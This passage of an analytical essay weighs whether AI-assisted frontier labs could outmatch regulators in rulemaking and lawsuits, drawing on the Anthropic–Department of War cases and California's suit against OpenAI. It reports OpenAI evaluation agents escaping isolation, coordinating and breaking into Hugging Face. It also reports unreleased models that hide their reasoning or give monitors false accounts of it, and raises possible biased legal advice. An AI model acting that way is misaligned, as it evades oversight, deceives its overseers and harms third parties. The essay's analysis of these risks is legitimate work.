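The company can start using a new model within days, while a public body may need months of approvals. It can act as soon as the rule is published, and it knows more about its own conduct than the regulator does. If the company is a frontier lab, its own models can also give legal advice, so a loophole that lets it keep improving them may help it find the next loophole. The state, however, writes the text, decides which activities need permission, and can spend months preparing a rule in private. It may also be able to obtain the best models or restrict access to them.

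The most common argument for the company's side is that the company needs only one loophole, while the government has to close them all. If a draft has ten loopholes and the agency's AI finds each with a probability of 90 percent, it has a 35 percent chance of finding all ten. At 99 percent, that chance is about 90 percent. At 61 percent, the trained Qwen model's rate, it is below 1 percent.

But the lab still has to find the loopholes that the agency misses. If both sides use similar models, the lab will miss most of them too, so the danger comes mainly from a gap between their models. Any loophole the lab finds also has to permit something it wants to do and last long enough to be worth using. The year that the A800 lasted would be long enough for a lab that replaces its best model every few months.

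The lab's private knowledge is a harder problem, because the agency can't remove it by buying a better model. The lab's engineers know which parts of training they could split up, move abroad or postpone, while the agency has to work these options out for itself. Public consultation helps less than it might, because a lab loses nothing by keeping quiet about a loophole, whereas it usually has to raise a legal objection to a draft in its comments or risk forfeiting it in court. Publishing the draft also lets rivals, journalists and researchers look for loopholes, and some will want to report what they find.

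The state's best advantage is that it decides what counts as compliance, but its power to close loopholes by rewriting the rules has limits. An agency can't go beyond its statute, so if the gap is in the statute, Congress has to act. The Constitution forbids punishing people for conduct that was legal at the time, so the lab may keep what it gained before the patch. The lab can also challenge an agency's patch, but it then has to win in court, where since *Loper Bright* the judge decides independently whether the statute allows the patch.

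### Rules, standards and licences

A rule sets in advance what is allowed, while a standard, such as a requirement to act reasonably, leaves that to a later decision-maker. Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards* argues that the choice between them depends largely on how often the law will apply. A rule costs more to write because someone has to investigate the possibilities beforehand, but a standard costs more each time someone has to work out what it requires. If a rule costs an extra $10 million to write and saves $50,000 per case, it is cheaper once it has applied to more than 200 cases.

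If AI cuts the extra drafting cost to $1 million, the rule pays for itself after 20 cases, which favours detailed rules for many more activities. But AI also helps companies invent workarounds that a rule's drafters didn't anticipate, and a standard can cover those without naming them. In the testing example, the agency could require tests for any model "likely to have dangerous capabilities, by whatever technical means". That would cover a lab that moved its computation from training to answering. The agency would have to decide each disputed case, though, and if hundreds of companies had different but plausible arguments, they could carry on while it worked through them. Early decisions would leave it fewer disputes to decide, since a ruling against one workaround deters others like it.

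A standard also gives a good advocate more to argue about than a numerical threshold does, since a lab can argue for weeks about which capabilities are dangerous. An agency that closes loopholes with standards therefore becomes more vulnerable to labs that litigate well, and makes it harder for honest companies to know in advance what they may do.

Tax systems combine the two approaches. A general anti-avoidance rule is a standard that applies on top of the detailed rules and lets the authorities cancel the tax benefit of an artificial scheme. Britain's version, from 2013, applies to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. A similar American statute, from 2010, requires a transaction to meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax and to have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. The investment fund scheme from o1-preview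 might well fail the American test.

Such a test would probably be weaker against an AI lab. An artificial tax scheme often serves only to reduce tax, but a lab that shifts computation from training to answering may also save money or serve its customers better, so the agency would struggle to show that the lab did it to avoid the rule.

Disclosure duties help a government notice loopholes sooner. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, publishes a list of abusive transactions that taxpayers must report if they use them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues took 29 of their 36 schemes from that list. The duty to notify the government about chips just below the export limits serves the same purpose. Such duties work best when the agency knows roughly where to expect trouble.

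Licensing goes further, because it prohibits an activity until the government approves it, so a company can't quietly use a loophole. But somebody still has to define which activities need a licence, and companies can design around that definition. The chip controls were a licensing system, and the A800 and H800 were designed not to need a licence. A broader definition leaves less room for this, but it delays more harmless products and gives the agency far more applications to read.

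### Testing a draft before it takes effect

Loopholes are easiest to close before anyone can use them. In 2022, Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed Shelter Check, an AI system. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) describes its aim as letting researchers, the IRS, Congress and courts find tax schemes before accountants and lawyers do. The 36 schemes are a step towards that aim. The team has shared all of them with IRS researchers but published only five, partly to avoid helping people who want to design new ones.

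*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) describes a prototype that represents tax rules as a formal model. Virtual agents explore what the model allows, and their profits help identify possible avoidance schemes. This makes the search more systematic, but translating law into code is expensive, and the translator has to settle ambiguities that a clever adviser would exploit. Liu and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning in the same way, with human experts verifying each result.

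Luukas Ilves, a former technology chief for the Estonian government, gave Claude and Gemini the country's gambling law and its amendment and asked whether they contained inconsistencies. Both immediately found an error, but Ilves already knew it was there and had picked out the right two documents. A fair test would mix flawed bills with sound ones and count the false alarms.

Ilves then spent three or four hours building a tool that checks every bill submitted to parliament. According to *From Slip-Up to Solution*, officials have already used it to find and correct mistakes. Ilves admits that some of its "high risk" warnings are pedantic. The tool also reads only the bill, not the existing law it would change. And a missing category of games is much easier to spot than a scheme that combines an investment fund, a pair of bets and the timing of a tax year.

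Other governments have given AI narrower tasks. Japan's Digital Agency uses it to screen draft laws for requirements such as paper documents, according to LOTI's *AI & Legislation Digitalisation*. George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026) describes an American pilot in which AI helped staff identify gaps in proposals and anticipate problems in carrying them out. According to government figures cited in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a British system sorted more than 50,000 responses about water regulation into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. A tool like that would make it harder for a lab to overwhelm an agency with comments.

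Legislatures have reasons to be wary of AI. *"Skrämmande": Nu skriver AI amerikanska lagförslag, och de är fulla av fel* (Staunstrup, 2026) relays a Politico report that lawyers in Congress spend longer correcting AI-generated drafts than they would need to write the bills themselves. *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president of the European Parliament has told members not to rely on AI when drafting laws. Both concern using AI to write laws. A model that writes poor bills may still be good at finding gaps in a bill written by a human, but officials who have had to correct AI drafts may be slow to try it.

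People can also use AI to put loopholes into a law on purpose. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea* warns that lobbyists could use it to write complex provisions with favours hidden in the special cases. A lab that offered helpful technical definitions to an overworked committee would be well placed to do this. The committee should therefore test the final text as well as the first draft, since in Estonia the wrong wording reappeared after someone had removed it.

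## What governments can do that other litigants cannot

Besides rewriting rules, governments have other powers that set them apart from other litigants. In the running example, federal officials could also investigate the lab, stop buying from it, ask the court to trust their judgement and enforce the order while the case continues. A better brief doesn't remove any of these powers, though it may persuade a judge that officials have misused one.

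### The powers and their limits

Congress can change the law in the middle of a lawsuit. In *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016), the Supreme Court upheld a statute about the assets at issue in a single case, identified by docket number. If the lab found a brilliant reading of the statute behind the agency's order, Congress could amend the statute before the judge ruled. Congress can't make courts reopen final judgments, but an injunction about future conduct can lose its basis when the law changes.

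The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish a named person or company without a trial, but courts may still uphold a law that targets a single lab. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a law that banned federal agencies from using the products of Kaspersky, a Russian software company, because the judges considered it a security measure and not a punishment. A lab's best protection is often political, since Congress is slow and the lab can lobby it.

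An agency with subpoena power can demand documents before it sues anyone, whereas a private plaintiff usually has to file a complaint and survive a motion to dismiss first. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency may investigate just to satisfy itself that a company is obeying the law, as long as the inquiry is within its authority and the demand is specific and relevant. The agency in the example could ask for the lab's safety tests and training records, which would reduce the advantage the lab gets from private knowledge. It probably couldn't get the legal analysis the lab's model produced for the lab's lawyers, because American law protects most work that lawyers prepare for litigation.

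The government can also stop buying from a company, and it has broad freedom to choose its suppliers. But it can't take work away from a contractor in retaliation for protected speech, and it normally has to give a company notice and a chance to respond before formally banning it from future contracts.

Judges give extra weight to officials' judgement in some fields, above all national security. In the contest model, this deference has the same effect as weakening the merits of the opponent's case. Suppose it cuts the lab's chance of winning an otherwise even case to 20 percent, or odds of one to four. To get back to even odds, the lab would need a fourfold lead in effective legal work if decisiveness is one, and a 16-fold lead if it is 0.5. But in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court said that national security doesn't relieve judges of their duty to decide, and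 that courts don't defer to the government's reading of the First Amendment.

Sovereign immunity means that nobody can sue the government without its consent. Congress has consented to suits that ask a court to set aside an unlawful agency order, but generally not to claims for profits lost while the order was in force. If an unlawful order costs a lab $100 million a month and a court takes six months to strike it down, the lab generally cannot recover the $600 million it lost.

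Governments can often act first, which is valuable in a legal dispute. A company that wants to stop a rival's conduct has to ask a judge for an injunction, while an agency can often issue an order itself. The other side then has to obey the order or persuade a judge to suspend it. Due process usually requires notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something important, but officials can skip this step in a genuine emergency.

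### Anthropic and the Department of War

The closest real case to the example began as a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes an initially good relationship, including a 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for the department's version of Claude had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, partly because it thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

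On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on March 3.

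Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes. The older one, section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over challenges under the 2018 law, so Anthropic filed one case there and another in San Francisco, both on March 9. The government therefore had two chances to keep Anthropic out. If a company has a 60 percent chance of defeating each designation, and the results are independent, it has only a 36 percent chance of defeating both.

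On March 26, Lin suspended the section 3252 designation and the wider bans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the government's lawyer agreed that Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic had no legal effect. When Lin asked why Hegseth had announced it, the lawyer said, "I don't know." A superhuman lawyer would still have had to defend the same announcement for the same client.

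On April 8, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during a war. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* reports that in the meantime the administration followed Lin's injunction and let employees and contractors keep using Claude.

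### Why Anthropic won in San Francisco

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, mainly because of the government's own record. The only rationale for the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic. He wrote it after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's staff explained in sworn statements that the company can't see, change or switch off a model running on the department's systems, and the government offered no evidence against this. It argued instead that Anthropic might hide flaws in a future version, but the department tests each version before using it.

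That left a lack of trust, which the memo attributed largely to Anthropic's behaviour in the press. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech. The stated fear of sabotage was also hard to believe because Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and the day after the designation Michael wrote to Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal.

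The department also made procedural mistakes. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered, but Hegseth's six letters to congressional committees discussed none. The department's regulations require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who wrote the assessment, was the under secretary for research and engineering. Software could have caught both mistakes by comparing the file with the statute and the regulations.

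Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also accepted that the department can choose its own AI supplier, and she did not order it to buy anything. This limited the value of the win, but the wider bans threatened Anthropic more than the loss of the department as a customer. Anthropic had expected several hundred million dollars of recurring public-sector revenue in 2026, and it estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars that year.

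### Why Anthropic lost in Washington

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. In an opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, emphasised that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," so in his reading it doesn't require a bad motive.

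Katsas also took a different view of Anthropic's inability to alter a model already in use, because the department will need new versions and Anthropic shapes their behavior through training. He worried that overly constrained models could shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside verbs such as "sabotage", so she thought it covered only deceptive and intentionally subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic could face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and being officially labeled a security threat.

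| Question | Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the statute cover? | An adversary who may covertly sabotage a system | Any person who may manipulate a product |
| Where could the risk come from? | No evidence of a risk specific to Anthropic | The training of each new version |
| Did the department consider milder measures? | Nothing in the record shows that it did | It could make a clean break to avoid delay and uncertainty |
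| Why did the department act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did the lack of advance notice matter? | Yes, and there was no emergency | No, because the department had to move quickly and Anthropic could respond later |

The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, so the two courts don't contradict each other on the statutes. But they disagree about the motive behind largely the same events. The panel may have formed its view of the motive early. Its April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation.

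Unlike a private litigant, a government can improve its position during a lawsuit by issuing an official decision that the court then relies on. The ruling on notice is an example. The department sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, after designating it, and Anthropic responded. The judges heard oral argument on May 19 and asked for more briefs two days later. On June 3, Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation. The majority then reasoned that Anthropic had already made its case to the Secretary and failed, so it could no longer show that the lack of earlier notice had harmed it.

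The delay before the ruling also helped the government. In early March the department ordered its units to remove Claude within 180 days, a deadline that would have passed in early September, before the D.C. Circuit ruled. The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

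Neither result is final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but estimating the odds would also require counting the petitions it turned down. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was on hold while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit.

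### What the split says about AI skill

There is no public evidence of how either side used AI in these cases, so we can't tell from them how much AI contributed to either result. But the same two parties fought over largely the same events and got opposite results within a month, so a theory of AI-driven litigation can't explain the difference by a steady gap in skill between them. The wording of the statutes and the choice of judges are much better explanations.

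If Anthropic had a decisive edge in 2026, it should have won both cases, so its loss in one is some evidence that it had no such edge or didn't use it. The evidence is weak for later years, because the lawyers wrote most of their briefs between March and August and models have improved quickly since. The loss is also little evidence against a smaller edge, which could have helped Anthropic win in San Francisco or gain Henderson's vote.

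The D.C. Circuit's rules kept the two sides' arguments roughly equal in length. Anthropic's main brief had 12,890 words and the government's had 12,966, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and each side had 15 minutes for oral argument. In the main round of briefing, 15 outside groups or individuals filed briefs supporting Anthropic and only one filed for the government. Fourteen of the briefs supporting Anthropic contained about 60,000 words, while the one supporting the government contained 3,157. Anthropic still lost, which suggests that a model's ability to produce large amounts of argument gives little advantage in such a court.

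Any competent lawyer could also have reached both readings in the central disagreement without unusual research. Henderson interpreted a word by looking at the words around it, a technique every American law student learns, and Katsas focused on how broadly Congress had defined the risk. A superhuman system might have found a third argument that persuaded Katsas or Rao, but nobody can tell from the opinions whether one exists.

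To win before a panel of three judges, the lab has to persuade at least two. If each judge independently had a 20 percent chance of siding with the lab, it would win only about 10 percent of the time. Judges discuss cases, so their votes aren't independent, but a panel still tends to lower a weak case's chance of winning.

In San Francisco, Anthropic benefited more clearly from its technical knowledge. Its employees knew what the company could do to a deployed model, and the department couldn't contradict them. A government with better engineers might have avoided claiming that there was a hidden off switch. It could also have put its best argument first. Thayer, who filed the only brief supporting the government in Washington, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the military faces operational uncertainty if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses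 of its technology. That argument doesn't depend on an off switch, and it resembles the one that persuaded the D.C. Circuit's majority.

Preparation could still matter at a hearing. Before the summary judgment hearing, Lin gave the lawyers on both sides the same list of five questions to be ready to answer, according to Lawfare. A good model could help either side draft and test its answers.

### California as plaintiff

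Most of the government's advantages in the Anthropic cases came from acting first and defending the decision later. California has a harder task in its case against OpenAI because, as the plaintiff, it has to prove its claims. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

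A court won't defer to these allegations as it might to a defence secretary's prediction about military risk. Whether an attack was foreseeable is also a question of degree, so good advocates have plenty to argue about. OpenAI can say that the attack seems predictable only in hindsight, while California can use discovery to look for warnings in the company's records.

California may have a better starting point than most plaintiffs, though. The independent evaluator METR investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. People would need a very long time to review the activity of so many agents, so both sides have a use for AI. If OpenAI's models are much better at finding the helpful passages, that could affect the result. But California can use a competitor's model without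 OpenAI's permission.

If California loses, its legislature can still write clearer safety duties for the future, which a private plaintiff can't do. But Congress can override state law, so a state's power to change the rules is less secure than the federal government's. The case is less than three weeks old, so it's too early to tell whether a lab's AI helps the lab against a state.

### How much AI the government can use

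A federal agency can afford any commercial model, but getting permission to use it may take a long time. Anthropic's top-secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, and in 2025 the company also had to obtain separate authorisations for unclassified and controlled information. If a lab's lawyers start using an internal model six months before its release, and the agency needs another 12 months after that to approve it, the lab has an 18-month lead in usable AI, even if the agency eventually buys the same model.

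Agencies can lose access to a model much faster than they gain it. On the day of Trump's announcement, the General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI platform for federal agencies, said it would immediately suspend all Anthropic models. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day. Any lawyer or rule-writer there who relied on it would have had to switch tools mid-task.

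The version an agency buys also matters. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. Still, lawyers investigating a cyberattack or a biological risk could face similar refusals.

Governments may be limited more by staffing than by software. Reuters found in July 2025 that 69 of the roughly 110 lawyers in the Justice Department's Federal Programs Branch, which defends federal policies in trial courts, had left since the November 2024 election or planned to leave. The department may have hired replacements since then. AI could do part of the missing lawyers' work, but someone still has to check the citations, talk to officials and sign the brief. Three lawyers appeared for the government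 when the D.C. Circuit case began, and their side won, so a shortage probably matters less in one high-priority case than across hundreds of ordinary ones.

It is hard to tell from public evidence how much the Justice Department's litigators use AI. More is known about plans to use it for drafting rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. Faster drafting won't help an agency in court if the draft ignores important objections. In the Anthropic dispute, the government produced its rationale within days and lost in San Francisco partly because the rationale was so thin.

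AI would help an agency most before the agency acts, because its lawyers can't add better reasons later. A model could check the record against every statutory requirement, look for contradictory statements and argue the lab's side while officials can still change their minds. It couldn't help if officials had already announced the result and only wanted a justification.

The executive order of June 2, 2026 does not solve the problem of access, although some writers suggest that it does by giving the government exclusive use of new models. Labs take part voluntarily, so a lab that expects to face the government in court can decline. The purpose of early access is security, and the testers who look for dangerous capabilities aren't the lawyers who write the government's briefs. Even if those lawyers did get access, it would last at most 30 days, a small part of a case that lasts for months.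 The order can still help officials learn what a new model can do, which might stop them from underestimating an opponent.

Compelling a lab to cooperate would be a stronger tool. Officials have considered it, as Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows. He chose the designation instead, so no court decided whether he could have forced Anthropic to drop its restrictions. A government that obtained a model by compulsion would need the lab's engineers to keep it working well.

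### Using an opponent's model, or refusing to

A government that needs its opponent's model can weaken its own case by using it. In April 2026, while both lawsuits were under way, Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, and offered it for defensive cybersecurity work. The company had briefed senior officials beforehand and later gave government partners access. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. Lin asked why the government would work with a company on something so sensitive if it considered that company an intolerable security risk, and found that the government had offered no evidence to explain this.

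The agency in the example might also worry that the lab could read its legal strategy. That risk depends on where the model runs. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts to Claude on military systems, but an agency using an ordinary online service would need to check what the company stores and who can read it.

Hidden bias is harder to rule out. A model might give slightly weaker advice to its maker's opponents, perhaps without anyone at the lab intending it. The agency could test for this by giving the model the same dispute twice, once with the lab's real name and once with an invented one. Experts would then compare the advice without knowing which was which. The agency would need many disputes to detect a small difference, and a capable model might identify the lab from the facts. Checking the advice against another company's model would be simpler.

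A government that bans its opponent's model altogether loses little if a competitor's is just as good. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest when Vals AI ran Harvey's legal tasks, so a federal lawyer who lost access to Claude could have switched to a model at least as good for that kind of work. The government would lose much more if one lab moved far ahead of the rest.

Switching to a competitor also works badly when the dispute concerns a rule for all frontier labs, because every company that makes a leading model would have an interest in the result, even if only one sued. The agency could prepare by buying a fixed copy of a good model before any dispute began and running it on government computers. According to the evidence in Lin's court, Anthropic couldn't alter or switch off such a copy after relations broke down. But the copy would fall further behind the lab's newest model every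 month, a drawback the D.C. Circuit's majority was referring to when it said the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

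## Whether a lead of months can become a lasting advantage

The agency in the running example will eventually have a model as good as the one the lab used against it, but by then it may be too late to challenge some of the lab's wins. How many depends on how far ahead the lab is and which legal steps are no longer available when the agency catches up.

### How long the lead is

The models that the leading labs sell are close in ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one index. In October, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 on it, and Google's best scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) equates 8 points on this index with about four months, so Google was perhaps six weeks behind. If the agency uses a rival's newest public model, the lab has little lead unless it has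 something better that it hasn't released.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind, but no lab can withdraw them from an agency that runs them on its own computers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the date a proprietary model first reached its score. On December 3, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. An agency that can't use Chinese models for confidential work is therefore almost six months behind the public frontier. These gaps grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when it came out on November 4.

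The lag varies by field. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. When Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones. A general index may therefore understate the gap on real assignments.

The gap between internal and public models matters most to the lab's case, but nobody has publicly estimated it in months. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than the ones they have released. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That is strong evidence of a gap in mathematics but weaker evidence of one in law, since the best general models don't always lead on legal tasks.

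Commercial pressure has limited this gap so far, because labs usually earn more from a model once they sell access to it. But people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. If the companies did, the gap would widen with each new model until a competitor released something as good.

The reasons for withholding these models also make them less useful in a lawsuit. Mills's sources describe models that hide their reasoning or give their monitors a false account of it. A sensible lawyer would not let such a model negotiate a settlement unsupervised. Having it draft a brief is less risky, because people can check the citations and arguments before filing.

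Having a better model is also different from using it well. Curl and colleagues argue that better models haven't yet produced more reliable legal products, because firms need time to change how they work and to train their staff. The lead that counts in court is therefore

effective lead = gap in access + agency's learning time − lab's learning time

Suppose the lab's lawyers get a model six months before the agency's. If the lab's lawyers take three months to learn to use it well and the agency's take 12, the effective lead is 15 months. But if the lab relies on an outside law firm that takes nine months, and the agency takes three, there is no lead.

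### What a month is worth

The contest model needs a productivity ratio, *k*, and not a number of months. If legal productivity doubles every *d* months, the lab's productivity in month *t* is proportional to 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>. The agency, *L* months behind, is where the lab was in month *t* − *L*. Dividing one by the other gives

*k* = 2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>

A lab that stays six months ahead of the agency keeps the same proportional advantage as long as the doubling time doesn't change, even though the agency's tools keep improving.

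Nobody has measured a doubling time for legal work, so the table uses the best-known figure from another field as a stand-in. That figure is METR's estimate, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are largely in software, and their length is the time they take skilled humans.

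| Lead | *k* | Even merits, *r* = 1 | Even merits, *r* = 0.25 | 10% case, *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.3 | 57% | 52% | 13% |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 64% | 54% | 17% |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 76% | 57% | 26% |
| 12 months | 10.1 | 91% | 64% | 53% |
| 18 months | 32 | 97% | 70% | 78% |

A six-month lead therefore helps a lot in a close case if decisiveness (*r*) is one, and much less if it is 0.25. At either value, it doesn't make a weak case likely to win. Raising a 10 percent chance of winning to 90 percent would take a lead of about 23 months if *r* is one, and almost four years if it is 0.5.

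Statistical uncertainty in METR's trend has a fairly small effect on these estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A change of that size would put *k* between 2.9 and 3.6 for a six-month lead. METR's (2026) earlier estimate of the doubling time, about 131 days for the period since 2023, gives a *k* of 2.6, which lowers the 76 percent figure to 72 percent.

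Whether the trend applies to law is much less certain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers fields beyond software, such as mathematics and computer use, but not law. Progress may also be slower on tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The second finding is relevant to law because judging arguments is a large part of a litigator's job.

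*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If legal productivity took a year to double, a six-month lead would give a *k* of only 1.4 and a 59 percent chance of winning an even case.

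Legal benchmarks don't settle the matter. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* collects public legal scores from 2023 to 2026, but the tests use different tasks and scoring rules. On Harvey's long assignments, the odds of a full pass rose almost fivefold between May and November, which would mean doubling about every 2.6 months, but different firms ran those two tests. If Artificial Analysis's own two runs were about four months apart, they suggest a doubling time closer to six months. The odds of passing a checklist also don't measure effective legal work per dollar.

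The formula also ignores the threshold below which both models can do a task. Mozilla makes a similar conversion for open-weight models, combining a lag of 4.4 months with a doubling time of 5.5 months to calculate that closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long. But in Mozilla's comparison, both kinds of model can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Likewise, if the agency's older model can already find every good argument in a dispute, the true *k* is close to one.

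### Gains that can outlast the lead

Precedent is the most valuable thing for a lab to win early, and the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* made it harder for agencies to escape. Before then, an agency could sometimes adopt its own reading of an ambiguous statute even after a court had chosen a different one. Now the court's reading binds the agency until a higher court or Congress changes it. The Supreme Court also left standing earlier decisions that had deferred to agencies under the approach it abandoned, so a precedent can survive after courts reject the reasoning behind it.

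A final judgment protects the winner more directly, because the loser can't bring the same claim again. In *Federated Department Stores v. Moitie* (1981), the Supreme Court applied this rule even though a later decision had undermined the first judgment. But the protection is narrower against the federal government, which can lose an issue to one company and argue it again against another under *United States v. Mendoza* (1984). A win for the lab wouldn't stop the agency from enforcing the same kind of order against a competitor in a different circuit.

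Settlements last because the parties agreed to them. If a court has made a settlement part of its own order, a party generally has to show that the facts or the law have changed significantly to get it changed. Using a better model to discover that the settlement was a bad deal wouldn't be enough. A lab with a temporary lead could therefore try to settle while its opponent still feared a trial.

Long contracts are less secure when the government is the customer, because federal contracts usually let the government terminate for convenience and pay the contractor's costs but not its expected profits. Contracts that promise particular treatment can be stronger. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the government had promised favourable accounting rules to buyers of failing savings banks, and Congress then changed the law. The new law remained in force, but the government was liable for breaking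 its promise.

A permit can also stay in force after the argument that won it has been refuted. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally has to give a licence holder notice and a chance to comply before withdrawing the licence. It can skip this if the violation was wilful or public safety requires it, and an AI regulator would often say that public safety did. A permit to build a data centre gives a more secure advantage, since the data centre may be running by the time anyone reconsiders the permit.

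An advantage written into a statute can last longest. In 1996, when the internet industry was young, Congress passed Section 230, which protects websites from most liability for what their users post. The next year a federal appeals court read the protection broadly in *Zeran v. America Online*, and other courts followed. Congress has narrowed it only slightly since, despite complaints from both parties. A favorable definition in the first major AI statute could last just as long.

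### Short deadlines and weaker tools

A short lead can do permanent damage through forfeiture, the loss of an argument because nobody raised it in time. In an ordinary federal appeal, the responding side has 30 days to answer the opening brief. If only a model released months later would find the best answer, it comes too late for that case.

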